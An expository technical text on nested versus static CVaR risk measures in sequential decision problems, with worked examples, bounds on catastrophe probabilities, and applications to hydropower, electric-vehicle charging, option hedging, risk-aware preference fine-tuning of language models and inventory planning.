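The planner can evaluate the slow repair under nested CVaR by starting Newton's method from the expected-cost values. The broken state has the higher cost, so the adversary doubles the breakdown probability to 0.2 and makes every repair fail. Solving the linear equations gives 6.43 for the working state and 10 for the broken state. The broken state still has the higher cost, so the adversary's choice doesn't change and the evaluation is complete after one step.

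With these values, the slow repair scores 1 + 0.9 · 10 = 10 and the fast one 2 + 0.9 · 6.43 = 7.79, so the owner switches to the fast repair. A second evaluation gives values of 3.05 and 4.75. The slow repair now scores 5.27 and the fast one 4.75, so policy iteration stops. Value iteration from zero needs 59 rounds before the contraction bound guarantees an error below 0.01. A planner who minimises expected cost would keep the slow repair.

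Without discounting, the value can be infinite even when the expected total is small. If the run ends as soon as a slow repair succeeds, the expected total is 2. Nested CVaR at α = 0.75 treats the chance of failure as 2/3 instead of 1/2, which raises the value to 3. At α = 0.5 it treats failure as certain, so the value is infinite.

*Risk-Averse Control of Undiscounted Transient Markov Models* (Çavuş and Ruszczyński, 2012) derives the dynamic programming equations for undiscounted problems. Even if the process ends under the true probabilities, these equations may not make sense. Çavuş and Ruszczyński call a system risk-transient if its risk stays finite over an infinite horizon, and they give conditions for this.

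They also show that a randomised policy may be strictly better than every deterministic one, which never happens under expected cost. For example, take the mean–semideviation measure, which is the mean plus the average amount by which the cost exceeds the mean. One option costs 8 with probability 3/4 and nothing otherwise, so its risk is 6 + 1.5 = 7.5. Another costs 6 with probability 0.9 and 14 with probability 0.1, so its risk is 6.8 + 0.72 = 7.52. Choosing between them with a fair coin gives a mean of 6.4 and a semideviation of 0.98, so the risk is 7.38.

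A recursion that minimises over single actions misses this improvement. One-step CVaR does not have this problem because it is a minimum of expectations, so the CVaR of a mixture is never below the lower of the two separate CVaRs.

### Learning a nested value from samples

When the transition probabilities are unknown, a learner has to estimate ρ(V(s′)) from observed transitions. Under expected cost, the value of a single observed next state is an unbiased estimate. This fails when ρ is nonlinear, because applying ρ to one observed value returns that value, and such values average to the expectation instead of ρ(V(s′)).

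Ruszczyński and Zhang describe a workaround for CVaR. By the minimisation formula, CVaR is the minimum, over a threshold θ, of an expectation. If the learner treats θ as part of its action, one observed move gives an unbiased estimate of that expectation. The agent chooses a new θ at each step and then discards it, whereas in Bäuerle and Ott's method for the CVaR of the total, the agent must keep track of the threshold throughout the run.

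For other measures, Ruszczyński and Zhang replace the one-step measure with a mini-batch version. A simulator draws N next states from the same state and action, and the learner applies a coherent measure to the N sampled values. The new measure is the expected result over all possible samples, and it is also coherent. If the base measure is the worst case, the new measure is the expected maximum of the N sampled values.

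For N = 2, the gamble in the running example has a value of 6 in the choice state, because at least one of two draws costs 8 with probability 3/4. The sure cost has a value of 5. From the start, the gamble has a value of 4.5 and the sure cost 3.75, so the learner takes the sure cost. A rare outcome of probability p receives a weight of at most Np, so this measure is much less risk-averse than the true worst case.

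To handle large problems, Ruszczyński and Zhang assume that the risk of every state and action is a weighted average of d unknown coherent measures, with known weights. Their algorithm learns from K episodes of H steps each. They prove that its regret, the total excess risk over the best policy, is at most of order d^(3/2) · H · N^(H−1) · √K with high probability, ignoring logarithmic factors. The average regret per episode therefore shrinks as K grows, but the bound grows exponentially with H. For N = 2, ignoring the factor H, each added step doubles the bound and quadruples the number of episodes needed to guarantee a given average regret. Ruszczyński and Zhang tested the method on an assignment problem with a known solution and on a bandit problem with a short horizon.

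### Must a rational planner be time-consistent?

Chow and Pavone say that applying a static measure to a multi-period problem makes risk preferences change "in a seemingly irrational fashion". They cite a portfolio problem in which a risk-averse investor using a static measure behaves as if risk-neutral at intermediate stages. Bäuerle and Ott's agent also behaves as if risk-neutral once it has used up its threshold.

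An agent that recomputes the CVaR of its remaining cost at every step can also end up paying more than necessary in every outcome. In the running example at α = 0.5, the agent initially rates the gamble at 4 and the sure cost at 5, but it foresees that it will take the sure cost at the choice state. It would therefore pay 0.5 at the start to have the sure option removed, for a CVaR of 4.5. If it then reaches the choice state, the gamble has a CVaR of 8, so it would pay 1 to get the sure option back. It ends up paying 0.5 or 6.5, when it could have paid 0 or 5. A nested planner would never pay to remove the option.

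Defenders of commitment can reply that this agent failed because it changed its criterion halfway. In Bäuerle and Ott's method, the agent keeps its remaining threshold, which is 0 in this example. In the choice state, the expected excess over that threshold is 4 for the gamble and 5 for the sure cost, so the agent gambles as planned and does not buy the sure option back. This plan also has the lower CVaR when evaluated at the start.

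Nested measures can assign different values to two policies with the same distribution of total cost. This distinction may be useful to someone who cares about when they learn of bad outcomes, but not to someone who cares only about the total cost.

Shapiro and Pichler objected that the principle of time consistency doesn't specify which criterion the agent uses later. Shapiro and Li take the objection further by considering any policy that no other policy beats uniformly, meaning that at each step every alternative has a positive probability of costing at least as much. For each such policy, they construct conditional risk measures under which it is time-consistent. The construction subtracts the policy's cost from each alternative's cost and evaluates the difference on the outcomes where the alternative costs at least as much.

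If the given policy is the gamble, the favourable outcome is the one in which the gamble costs 0, and there the sure cost is worse by 5. If the given policy is the sure cost, the favourable outcome is the one in which the gamble costs 8, and there the gamble is worse by 3. Either policy is time consistent under a measure built to suit it. Shapiro and Li note that these measures depend on the chosen policy and are not law-invariant, so nobody would propose them to describe sensible preferences. But they do show that time consistency alone excludes very little.

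The disagreement is then about whether the later assessment may take into account runs that never reached the choice state. The static planner's best action in that state depends on those runs, for example on whether ending at once costs 0 or 6. On one view, a rational agent should ignore them because they can no longer happen. On the other, the agent chose a policy for the whole set of runs, and learning which run it is in gives it no reason to abandon that policy.

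Whether the decision maker can commit to a policy often matters more than which view is right. A controller that executes a stored table over states and thresholds commits automatically. A hospital board that meets after every bad month can revise its plan each time. If it does, a CVaR computed on the assumption that it won't is the value of a policy nobody follows.

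## What a nested risk value says about the total cost

A nested planner computes one number for the start state. That number constrains the distribution of the total cost C, and the dual form of CVaR gives both an upper and a lower limit. With one-step CVaR at α = 0.1, however, the number is not the average cost of the worst 10% of runs, or of any other fraction that the planner chose.

### Between the mean and a much stricter CVaR

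Let T be the number of random steps in a run, with no discounting. The nested adversary may multiply each transition probability by up to 1/α. Leaving them all unchanged gives the mean total cost, so the nested value is at least E[C].

Over a whole run the factors multiply to at most 1/αᵀ. The adversary for the static CVaR at level αᵀ may choose any distribution that raises no run's probability by more than that factor, including every distribution that the nested adversary can produce. Therefore

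E[C] ≤ nested CVaR at level α ≤ CVaR of C at level αᵀ.

If the level varies from step to step, the product of the levels replaces αᵀ. Pichler and Schlotter (2018), in *Martingale Characterizations Of Risk-Averse Stochastic Optimization Problems*, credit the upper bound to Xin and Shapiro. In Rigter's two-step chain, the nested value at α = 0.5 was 4 and the static CVaR was 3. The upper bound is exact there because the CVaR at level 0.25 is also 4.

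Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian (2011), in *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures*, show that no larger level works in general. On a tree with N equally likely outcomes at every step and one-step levels of at least 1/N, the nested value is at most the static CVaR at level ε for every possible cost if and only if the product of the one-step levels is at least ε.

This product shrinks quickly. With α = 0.5 and 20 steps, it is about one in a million, so the upper limit is the average cost of the worst millionth of runs. In a run with no fixed length, the product falls to zero and the upper limit becomes the worst possible total.

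A planner could raise the one-step level to compensate. For the levels to multiply to 0.05 over 100 steps, each must be about 0.97. The nested value is then never above the static CVaR at 0.05, but it may be far below it. For 100 fair coins that each cost 0 or 1, the nested value is 51.5, while the static CVaR is about 60.

### From the nested value to a catastrophe probability

Let V be the nested value of a policy whose costs are all non-negative. Since E[C] ≤ V, Markov's inequality gives

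P(C ≥ c) ≤ V/c.

This uses only the fact that V is at least the mean. Taking the one-step CVaR into account gives a sharper bound for any number of steps, whenever V < c:

P(C ≥ c) ≤ 1 − (1 − V/c)^α.

To prove it, let S be the probability, given everything known so far, that the total cost C stays below c. Let N be the nested CVaR of a cost of 1 that the agent incurs if C reaches c. The claim is that 1 − N ≤ S^(1/α) at every step. At the end of the run, both sides are 0 if C reached c and 1 otherwise.

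Now suppose the claim holds one step later. Among the fraction α of next outcomes with the lowest S, let a be the average S and m the highest. All other outcomes have S of at least m, so the current S is at least αa + (1 − α)m. This is at least a^α · m^(1−α) by the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. Raising both sides to the power 1/α gives S^(1/α) ≥ a · m^(1/α−1).

By the claim for the next step and the monotonicity of CVaR, the current 1 − N is at most the average of S^(1/α) over that worst fraction. Every S in that fraction is at most m, so this average is at most a · m^(1/α−1), and the claim follows. Finally, C is always at least c times the cost of 1, so V ≥ cN, and rearranging gives the bound.

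| V/c | Markov's inequality | Sharper bound, α = 0.5 | Sharper bound, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.051 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.293 | 0.067 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.684 | 0.206 |

A nested CVaR of at most 0.63c guarantees that P(C ≥ c) is at most α, for any level α and any run length. A nested CVaR just below c does not guarantee this, as the last row shows, although a static CVaR just below c does.

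The nested value alone cannot give a much tighter bound for long runs. Suppose that each of 1,000 steps has a 0.0001 chance of a catastrophe that costs c and ends the run. At α = 0.1 the nested value is 0.632c, and both the bound and the true probability are about 0.095.

### Nested values that are too high

If each of 100 fair coin tosses costs 0 or 1, the one-step CVaR of every toss at α = 0.5 is 1, so the nested value is 100. The static CVaR of the total cost at the same level is about 54. A planner that uses the nested value therefore plans for every toss to cost 1, which has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰.

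The gap widens with the length of the run. For T coins, the nested value exceeds the mean by T/2 because the nested adversary makes every toss bad. The static CVaR exceeds the mean by only about 0.4√T, since good and bad tosses largely cancel.

Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, give a small decision problem where this matters. With rewards converted to costs, the agent can accept a certain cost of 4 and stop. If it continues, it has a 0.9 probability of receiving a reward of 2 and a 0.1 probability of reaching a second choice. From there, a cost of 5 is possible only after three more events, each with probability 0.1, so its probability from the start is one in 10,000.

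At α = 0.1, one-step CVaR treats an event with probability 0.1 as certain, so the cost of 5 carries back undiminished through all four steps and the nested planner chooses the certain cost of 4. Continuing and then taking the safer action at the second choice has no cost except for a remote chance of the 5, and the static CVaR of that plan is only 0.005. Gagne and Dayan's nested agent likewise gives up at the first step in a grid with a lava pit along its lower edge, at a risk level where an agent that commits to a plan heads for the goal.

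### Nested values that are too low

A second example shows that a nested CVaR can be lower than the static CVaR at the same level, so it is not a safe upper limit. Iancu and colleagues report that managers they spoke to expected nesting to be overly conservative, because it compounds risk over time.

With probability 1/2 the agent pays 1. Otherwise it faces a cost of 1,000 with probability 0.0004. At α = 0.5 the second branch has a CVaR of 0.8, which is less than 1, so the worst half of outcomes at the first step is the branch where the agent pays 1, and the nested value is 1. But the worst half of all runs consists of the 0.02% that cost 1,000 and another 49.98% that cost 1, so the static CVaR is 1.40.

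The nested calculation reduces each branch to a single number and then discards the better branch, including its rare disaster. The static CVaR is computed from the worst individual runs across both branches. For non-negative costs, the static CVaR is at most E[C]/α, so it is never more than V/α, which is twice the nested value here. The bounds on the catastrophe probability also still hold. For c = 1,000, the sharper bound is 0.0005, and the true probability is 0.0002.

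Making the first step more cautious does not help, since the worst case over the two branches is still 1. Iancu and colleagues show that replacing the risk measure with the worst case in the last step always gives an upper bound on the static measure, but replacing it in the first step may not. Replacing it with the expectation in either step always gives a lower bound.

For two steps with N equally likely outcomes each, the nested CVaR is guaranteed to be at least the static CVaR at level ε if and only if the first step's level is at most the larger of ε and 1/N, and the second step's level is at most the larger of 1/N and Nε − N + 1. At level 1/N, CVaR is the worst-case cost, because it covers only one outcome. With ten outcomes per step, the second step can be less strict than the worst case only if ε is above 0.91, a level that is hardly risk-averse.

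### The tightest time-consistent upper bound

Iancu and colleagues prove that every coherent static risk measure has a tightest upper bound among time-consistent coherent measures, which can be computed with a Bellman recursion. A known construction produces this bound. It collects every one-step distribution that the static measure's adversary could bring about at each point in a run, then lets a new adversary choose any of them at each point, regardless of its choices elsewhere.

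Their example is a coin tossed twice, with a chance of heads of either 0.4 or 0.6 and a cost of 100 if the two tosses differ. The static adversary must choose one bias for both tosses, so the expected cost is 48 with either choice. The new adversary may change the bias after seeing the first toss, so it can make the second toss differ with probability 0.6, which raises the value to 60.

When the static measure is CVaR at level ε, the construction gives a nested CVaR with levels that depend on how likely the history so far was. If the run has reached a point that has probability p from the start, the level there is

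(p − 1 + ε)/p if p is above 1 − ε, and the worst case otherwise.

The worst case appears because a static adversary can put almost all its weight on other runs. It can then put the tiny remainder on the single worst outcome in this part of the tree, because so small a weight stays within the limit of 1/ε however it is divided.

At the first step p is 1, so the level is ε, and later steps are only more cautious. For the 100 coins and ε = 0.9, the levels at the first four tosses are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, and every later toss is valued at its worst case. The tightest upper bound is about 99, while the static CVaR is about 51. In the example with the 1,000, the static CVaR is 1.40 but the tightest upper bound is 1,000. The branch with the disaster has probability 1/2, so it is valued at its worst case.

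A nested lower bound can approximate the static CVaR more closely than a nested upper bound. With two steps, ten equally likely outcomes at each, and ε = 0.05, the best nested lower bound uses the level √0.05, about 0.22, at both steps. By Iancu and colleagues' formula, the static CVaR is at most 2.24 times this bound when costs are non-negative, so a planner can multiply the bound by 2.24 to get a valid upper limit. The best nested upper bound in this example is the worst possible total, which can be five times the static CVaR.

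This approach is harder to extend to long runs. For CVaR, multiplying the levels is enough to check that a nested value never exceeds the static one. To check the reverse or find the right factor, their algorithm needs time of order N^(T²), which is about 10³⁰ even for N = 2 and T = 10.

Iancu and colleagues show that, for the wider class of measures that average CVaRs over several levels, it is NP-hard in general to test whether one measure dominates another or to compute the factor between them, even with a single step. They prove this by constructing two measures whose ratio reaches its largest possible value only if some set of outcomes has a total probability exactly equal to a given value. Deciding whether such a set exists is the NP-hard subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of a given list of whole numbers add up to a target.

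### When the agent learns of the cost

Suppose a cost of 100 occurs with probability 0.01, and α = 0.1. If a single event causes the cost, the one-step CVaR is 10. If the cost requires two successive events with probability 0.1 each, the second-step CVaR is 100 once the first event has occurred, and the first-step CVaR is also 100, so the nested value is 100. The total cost has the same distribution in both cases, so its static CVaR is 10 in both.

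These two cases are close to the extremes. No nested value can exceed the worst total, which is 100. The inequality behind the sharper bound implies that none can be below 100 · (1 − 0.99¹⁰), or 9.56. The value approaches this limit when the 1% chance is split into small chances over many steps. A planner who knows only that the nested value is 100 cannot tell whether the cost of 100 is certain or happens once in a hundred runs.

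Without discounting, the time at which the agent incurs a cost doesn't affect the nested value, because a cost that is already known is just added to it. Zhao, Aguilar Escamill and colleagues (2024) prove in *RA-PbRL* that, for a family of nested measures that includes CVaR, rewarding the agent step by step gives the same value as giving it the whole total at the end. The value does depend on how the uncertainty resolves in between, and so on how the modeller divides the process into steps. Merging two steps into one, or splitting one into two, can change the nested value without changing the costs. Su and colleagues describe the dependence on the sequence of rewards as complex and unpredictable.

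Losing law invariance can even make a planner choose the policy that is worse at every threshold. Iancu and colleagues give an example with two steps and four equally likely outcomes at each step, used here with costs of 0 and 1 and a level of 0.75.

| Plan | After the first step | P(C = 1) | Static CVaR | Nested CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | in two cases a sure cost of 1, in two cases a cost of 1 with probability 1/2 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.89 |
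| Y | in three cases a cost of 1 with probability 3/4, in one case no cost | 0.56 | 0.75 | 1 |

Plan Y is less likely than plan X to cost 1 and never costs more than 1, yet the nested planner prefers X. This does not violate monotonicity, which compares two costs outcome by outcome, because after some first steps Y is more likely than X to incur a cost. Iancu and colleagues use the example to show that nested CVaR is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the static CVaR at the same level.

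### Nested VaR

The lower limit E[C] depends on the risk measure never being below the mean, which is true of CVaR but not of VaR. Suppose each of 100 steps has an independent 1% chance of disaster. At a level of 0.05, the VaR of each step is 0 because the chance of disaster is below the level, so the nested VaR is also 0.

But 63% of runs contain at least one disaster, and the average run contains one. The VaR of the total at the same level is three disasters. The nested value of 0 cannot bound the catastrophe probability, because it would still be 0 in a run of 1,000 steps, where a disaster is almost certain. If each step is a fair coin toss instead, the nested value is too high. Each toss has a VaR of 1, so the nested value is again 100.

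In this example, the exact recursion for nested VaR would add nothing for a 1% chance of disaster at every step, so minimizing it would mean accepting that chance for any saving, however small. Nested CVaR at 0.05 errs on the safe side, with a value of 20 times the cost of one disaster, compared with about 3.4 times for static CVaR.

### Catastrophic states

Papers on reinforcement learning often recommend nested CVaR, which they call iterated CVaR, as a way to keep an agent out of disastrous situations. Deng, Khan and Zou (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, contrast it with static CVaR and describe it as "preventing the agent from entering catastrophic states at any point in the trajectory".

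This is accurate in a limiting case that Deng and colleagues treat separately. If α is smaller than every non-zero transition probability, the one-step CVaR is the value of the worst possible next state. The nested value is then the worst total that can occur with positive probability. If the nested value is below c, the catastrophe probability is zero, and if any policy can guarantee a total below c, the recursion finds one that does.

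At larger levels the planner weighs a catastrophic state against other costs. Suppose that at each step the agent either incurs a certain cost of 11 or takes a 0.001 chance of a catastrophe that costs 1,000. At α = 0.1 the gamble has a one-step CVaR of 10, so the nested planner gambles every time. Over 100 steps, 9.5% of runs contain an avoidable catastrophe. A cost of 1,000 may be too low for what the designer has in mind, but if a higher cost prevents the gamble, the protection comes from the size of the cost and not from the nesting.

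A small α also has a weakness when the agent cannot rule out the catastrophe, because one-step CVaR does not distinguish between probabilities at or above α. If one action leads to the catastrophe with probability 0.1 and another with probability 0.9, both have a CVaR of 1,000 at α = 0.1, and the recursion permits either. The planner needs a second criterion to break such ties. For static CVaR, Rigter's algorithm picks the policy with the best expected value among those with the best CVaR.

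## Nested risk measures in practice

Applications rarely use pure one-step CVaR. Most mix it with the mean at every step:

ρ(X) = (1 − λ) E[X] + λ CVaR(X), with λ between 0 and 1.

In this mean–CVaR measure, the expectation breaks ties that CVaR alone leaves. Jiang and Powell note in their paper on quantile-based risk measures that it also keeps decisions from depending only on the tail. The measure is coherent and never below the mean, so the recursion still works and, for non-negative costs, a nested value V still guarantees P(C ≥ c) ≤ V/c.

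Planners usually solve the nested problem for several values of α and λ, simulate each policy, and keep one with acceptable results, as Jiang and Powell (2018) describe in *Practicality of Nested Risk Measures for Dynamic Electric Vehicle Charging*. They seldom treat the nested value as a forecast. The risk they check in simulation usually differs from the nested objective. For example, a study of credit limits measured the frequency of negative profits, and a study of share trading measured the mean cost of the worst 30% of samples.

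### Hydropower

A hydropower operator decides how much water to release and how much fuel to burn. Releasing water costs nothing today, but if the reservoir is empty during a drought, the operator must rely on expensive thermal power or cut supply. In Brazil, hydropower supplied 57.7% of electricity in 2025, with more than 160 plants arranged along shared rivers (Brigatto, Street and Dias Garcia, 2026, *How optimistic inflow forecasts distort dispatch, prices, and contracts*).

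A table over all those reservoir levels would be far too large, so planners use stochastic dual dynamic programming, which Pereira and Pinto introduced in 1991. It approximates the value function with a growing set of planes, which requires the function to be convex in the stored water. Coherent one-step measures preserve convexity, so mean–CVaR fits the method, but VaR does not.

Jiang and Powell report that Brazil's National System Operator adopted a monthly planning model that uses nested mean–CVaR. Maceira and colleagues described the model in 2015. According to Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, the aim was to avoid unacceptable cuts in supply when inflows are critically low. Maceira and colleagues compared combinations of α and λ by expected operating cost and expected energy not supplied.

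Some combinations worked as intended, reducing the shortfall at a higher cost, but others raised both. Maceira and colleagues called these the "undesirable region" and attributed them to preventive cuts, in which a very cautious plan reduces supply now to save water for a worse drought. Jiang and Powell see a similar reversal in a 2013 study of the Brazilian system by Shapiro and colleagues, who judged policies by the 90%, 95% and 99% quantiles of cost. More one-step risk aversion therefore did not reliably reduce the risk that the planners cared about.

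Philpott and de Matos applied the same measure to hydropower in 2012 and counted how often national storage fell below a minimum. They acknowledged that the nested objective "is arguably different from focusing on the distribution of the total annual cost".

The parameters are easy to interpret for a single month. *Risk Neutral Reformulation Approach to Risk Averse Stochastic Programming* (2019) tests a simplified Brazilian system with λ = 0.2 and α = 0.05, over 120 monthly stages with 100 equally likely inflow outcomes each. Each month, the recursion gives the worst five outcomes a combined weight of 0.8 · 5% + 20%, or 24%, instead of 5%.

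The interpretation does not hold over the whole run. The adversary can multiply the probability of a bad outcome by 4.8 each month, so after 119 random months the general upper bound on the nested value is the static CVaR at a level of about 10⁻⁸¹, one no operator would choose.

The average total cost of simulated runs estimates a policy's value under expected cost, but under a nested measure it estimates only the mean, not the nested value. *A Multicut Approach to Compute Upper Bounds for Risk-Averse SDDP* (2023) states that traditional sampling therefore gives an incorrect upper bound, and proposes a better bound. Its test cases include the Colombian system, with 38 reservoirs, at α = λ = 0.5.

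Brazil's droughts then showed how much the result depends on the forecast. According to Brigatto and colleagues, official forecasts overestimated inflows from 2013 to 2021, and the official method kept postponing thermal generation while reservoirs fell. The authorities repeatedly overrode it with emergency generation, which cost consumers more than 3.8 billion dollars in the 2021 crisis.

Brigatto and colleagues trace the bias to a forecasting model that pulls inflows back towards their historical mean, although they note that the overrides may also have had other causes. Mean–CVaR only reweights the outcomes in the forecast, so it can offset such a bias only if the extra weight happens to match the error.

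### Charging electric cars

Jiang and Powell's own application is small enough that the surrogate can be compared with its target. A driver reserves a charger, often for longer than a full charge takes, so the station can wait for the electricity price to fall. If the car is not adequately charged when the driver returns, the station pays compensation. Every 15 minutes the station decides how much to charge, knowing the battery level and the current price. Jiang and Powell fitted the prices to Californian market data and estimated parking times from garages in Santa Monica.

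The practical risk is the probability that the battery is at most 70% full when the driver returns. The policy with the lowest expected cost earns $11.30 per reservation but leaves the battery at or below 70% in 65.5% of cases. Charging continuously from the start always leaves it above 70% but earns $1.90 per reservation.

The surrogate is nested mean–CVaR with the same α and λ at every step. Jiang and Powell solved it for 110 combinations of α and λ, simulated each policy 100,000 times, and fitted smooth surfaces to the resulting profits and failure rates. For each limit on the failure probability, they then picked the combination with the highest fitted profit.

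| Limit on failure probability | λ | α | Failure probability achieved | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.086 | 0.002 | $2.74 |
| 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.112 | 0.041 | $3.25 |
| 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.095 | $3.94 |

The chosen policies met all ten limits that Jiang and Powell tried between 0.01 and 0.10. However, the station's operator could not have inferred the failure probability from the parameters, because α stays near 0.1 in the table while the failure probability changes by a factor of almost 50.

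The fitting step relies on the failure rate falling as one-step risk aversion rises. Jiang and Powell prove this for chargers that can fill the battery within one step, because a more risk-averse policy then never leaves the car with less charge. For slower chargers, their proof covers changes in risk aversion at the first step only, and they report that the failure rate sometimes rises with risk aversion instead.

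They compare the surrogate with the two extreme policies but not with the best policy for the practical problem, which they treat as intractable. The problem is tractable for this risk because whether the car is undercharged depends only on the final battery level, which is already part of the state. If the station adds a penalty for ending at or below 70%, the problem becomes an ordinary expected-cost MDP over the same states.

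For each penalty, the solution earns the highest profit of any policy that fails no more often. The station can raise the penalty until the failure rate is low enough. A nested surrogate is more useful when the practical risk depends on something the state doesn't include, such as the total cost so far.

### Hedging an option

Zhang and Godin (2026), in *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures*, train a nested agent and a static agent on the same problem. A trader sells a one-year call option for about 12 dollars on a basket of four bank stocks initially worth about 100 dollars. The trader then adjusts the stock holdings every day for 252 days to limit the final loss, and pays 0.1% on each trade.

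Both agents are neural networks that learn from simulated prices. The nested agent minimises one-step CVaR applied every day, and the static agent minimises the CVaR of the final loss. Zhang and Godin train six versions of the nested agent, each with a different scoring function used to train the network's risk estimates. The table shows the logarithmic version. The nested values are the network's own estimates minus the premium with interest, so that all columns are net losses in dollars.

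| α in training | Nested value | CVaR of final loss at 0.05, nested agent | CVaR of final loss at 0.05, static agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.075 | 103 | 4.97 | 4.09 |
| 0.05 | 125 | 4.89 | 4.16 |
| 0.025 | 191 | 5.87 | 4.34 |
| 0.01 | 384 | 8.92 | 7.60 |

At α = 0.05 the nested value is about 25 times the same policy's tail loss and exceeds the starting price of the whole basket. A trader who set aside capital equal to the nested value would hold far too much. Zhang and Godin give ratios between 4.8 and 18.6, but they compare the nested value with the static agent's CVaR and leave the premium out of both. Subtracting the premium from both makes the ratio larger.

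As the one-step level was tightened from α = 0.05 to α = 0.01, the nested value tripled and the final tail loss nearly doubled instead of falling. Some of this may be training error, since extreme losses are rare in the samples, but Maceira and colleagues found the same kind of reversal.

The nested value is also hard to estimate. Zhang and Godin checked two versions at α = 0.05 against a slower method based on nested simulation. Before they subtracted the premium, the logarithmic version's network gave 137, compared with 150 from the slower method. For the other version, the values were 108 and 154.

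All six nested versions had worse tail outcomes at the end of the year than the static agent when α was 0.075, 0.05 or 0.025. At α = 0.05 they lost about 1.1 dollars on average, while the static agent gained 0.2. The nested versions' results varied less, with standard deviations of 1.7 to 1.9, compared with 2.6 for the static agent. Zhang and Godin explain that the static agent holds more stock and uses the expected return as a buffer against losses.

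At α = 0.01, four of the six nested versions beat the static agent even on the static agent's own objective. A well-trained static agent could not lose by more than sampling noise, so its training probably failed, as Zhang and Godin also suspect.

The static agent may also have been at a disadvantage throughout. Zhang and Godin leave the trader's cash account out of the state because CVaR is translation invariant. This is valid for the nested agent, but the static agent can miss its best policy if the state doesn't include the cost so far.

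The nested agent did better than the static agent on options with less time left. With six months to go, the CVaR of the final loss at 0.05 was 3.64 for the logarithmic version of the nested agent and 4.35 for the static agent, both trained at α = 0.05. With two months left, the figures were 3.58 and 4.63. This difference matters more to a trader whose manager assesses the remaining risk every month than to one who answers only for the result at the end of the year. A static agent trained on a six-month horizon would be a fairer comparison for the six-month figures.

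### Fine-tuning language models

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which people preferred to the other. It trains the model to favour the preferred response while staying close to a reference model. *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies risk measures to this process token by token, where a token is a word or part of a word. Each token is one step, and the state is the prompt plus the text so far.

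One argument for nested measures is that a static measure can require a policy that depends on history. That argument has little force here because the state already contains the whole history. Any cost the text has accumulated is a function of the state, so a policy for a static measure would need to store only the starting threshold in addition to the state.

The loss they derive adds up one-step risks along the response, so it is not a nested value either. At each position, it takes the one-step risk of log(p/q), where p is the reference model's probability for a possible next token and q is the trained model's. In a nested measure, the risk at one position would enter the risk at the position before.

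This measure can also overlook a new kind of bad output. Suppose the trained model gives 1% probability to a harmful token that the reference model almost never produces, and multiplies the probabilities of all other tokens by 0.99. The log ratio is about 0.01 for the other tokens and strongly negative for the harmful one. The one-step CVaR is therefore about 0.01 at any tail level, however harmful the token is.

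Zhang and colleagues measured the average drift from the reference model, how accurately the trained model ranked the preferred response above the rejected one, and the win rate in pairwise comparisons of generated responses. They used small models, GPT-2 Large and two Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. Models trained with their method usually drifted less than those trained with the alternatives, at similar or better accuracy. The method's length-controlled win rate was 55.7%, compared with 52.2% for the closest token-level method without a risk measure and 44.7% for DPO. The paper is inconsistent about which model was the opponent.

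None of these measurements covers the tail of whole responses, such as how often a complete answer is harmful or how bad the worst 1% of answers are. A model that never drifted from its reference model would produce harmful answers just as often as the reference does. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not be fully effective for harmful content moderation and toxicity detection. For those tasks they recommend modelling costs separately from rewards and accounting for the distribution of the costs.

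### Choosing and explaining the risk level

Jiang and Powell say the main obstacle to using nested measures is that they lack a clear economic interpretation. An operator can explain that the plan gives the worst 5% of next month's outcomes a weight of 24%, but not what this implies for the year. Opinions also differ on how cautious a single step should be. In their other paper, Jiang and Powell note that some practitioners in finance and insurance find CVaR too conservative.

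*Risk-aware stochastic scheduling of multi-market energy storage systems* (2025) argues against putting a weighted CVaR in the objective, because an operator cannot turn the weight into an upper limit on risk. It recommends minimising expected cost subject to a limit on CVaR. The operator first solves the problem without the limit, notes the resulting CVaR, and then tightens the limit in stages while watching the cost rise. This works in that setting because the CVaR is static and describes the operator's actual losses. A limit on the nested value would be harder to set. In the hedging study, a trader who wanted a tail loss of about 5 dollars would have had to allow a nested value of 125.

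The remaining option, which Jiang and Powell took, is to treat α and λ as tuning parameters and show the decision maker only the simulated results. For the charging station, 100,000 runs are enough to check a failure rate of 1%, but not the rate of a rare catastrophe. If none of the runs ends in catastrophe, the true probability could still be as high as about 3 in 100,000 at 95% confidence, and the planner has no information for choosing between policies below that rate.

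## An inventory problem solved by each approach

Jiang and Powell could not say how much worse their surrogate performed than the best policy for the practical risk, because they treated that policy as infeasible to compute. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* measures this kind of loss directly, on a store inventory problem small enough to solve exactly.

The store sells one product over 10 periods, has room for 10 units and starts empty. In each period it holds x units, orders a more, and meets a random demand D with a binomial distribution, as if each of ten customers bought a unit with probability 1/2. Unsold units stay in stock. The profit for the period is

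4 min(D, x + a) − x − (3 + 2a).

Each sale brings in 4, each unit in stock at the start of the period costs 1 to hold, and an order of *a* units costs 3 + 2*a*. Restocking to 6 units in every period except the last, and to 5 in the last, earns 52.1 on average, so the best mean profit μ* is at least 52.1.

The paper maximises profit, so the cost C here is minus the total profit. A profit of μ*/4 or less is then the event C ≥ −μ*/4, and the paper's negative risk parameters become positive values of β. The tables below show profits, so a higher VaR or CVaR is better.

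### The optimality front

For each value of β, the entropic recursion returns one policy. As β rises from zero, the best policy changes only at isolated values, called breakpoints, because E[exp(βC)] is a finite sum of exponentials in β. If the total cost C can take n values, two policies with different distributions of C give the same E[exp(βC)] for at most n − 1 values of β. The paper calls the set of policies that are optimal on some interval of β the optimality front. In the running example, the front has two policies: the gamble, which is optimal for β up to 0.1305, and the sure cost, which is optimal above that.

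The proved limit on the number of breakpoints is too loose to be useful in practice. For this store it exceeds 10²⁰⁰, while the computed front has 20 policies. Neighbouring policies on a front also tend to be very similar. In a model with randomly drawn rewards and transition probabilities, they almost surely differ in a single action, in one state at one step.

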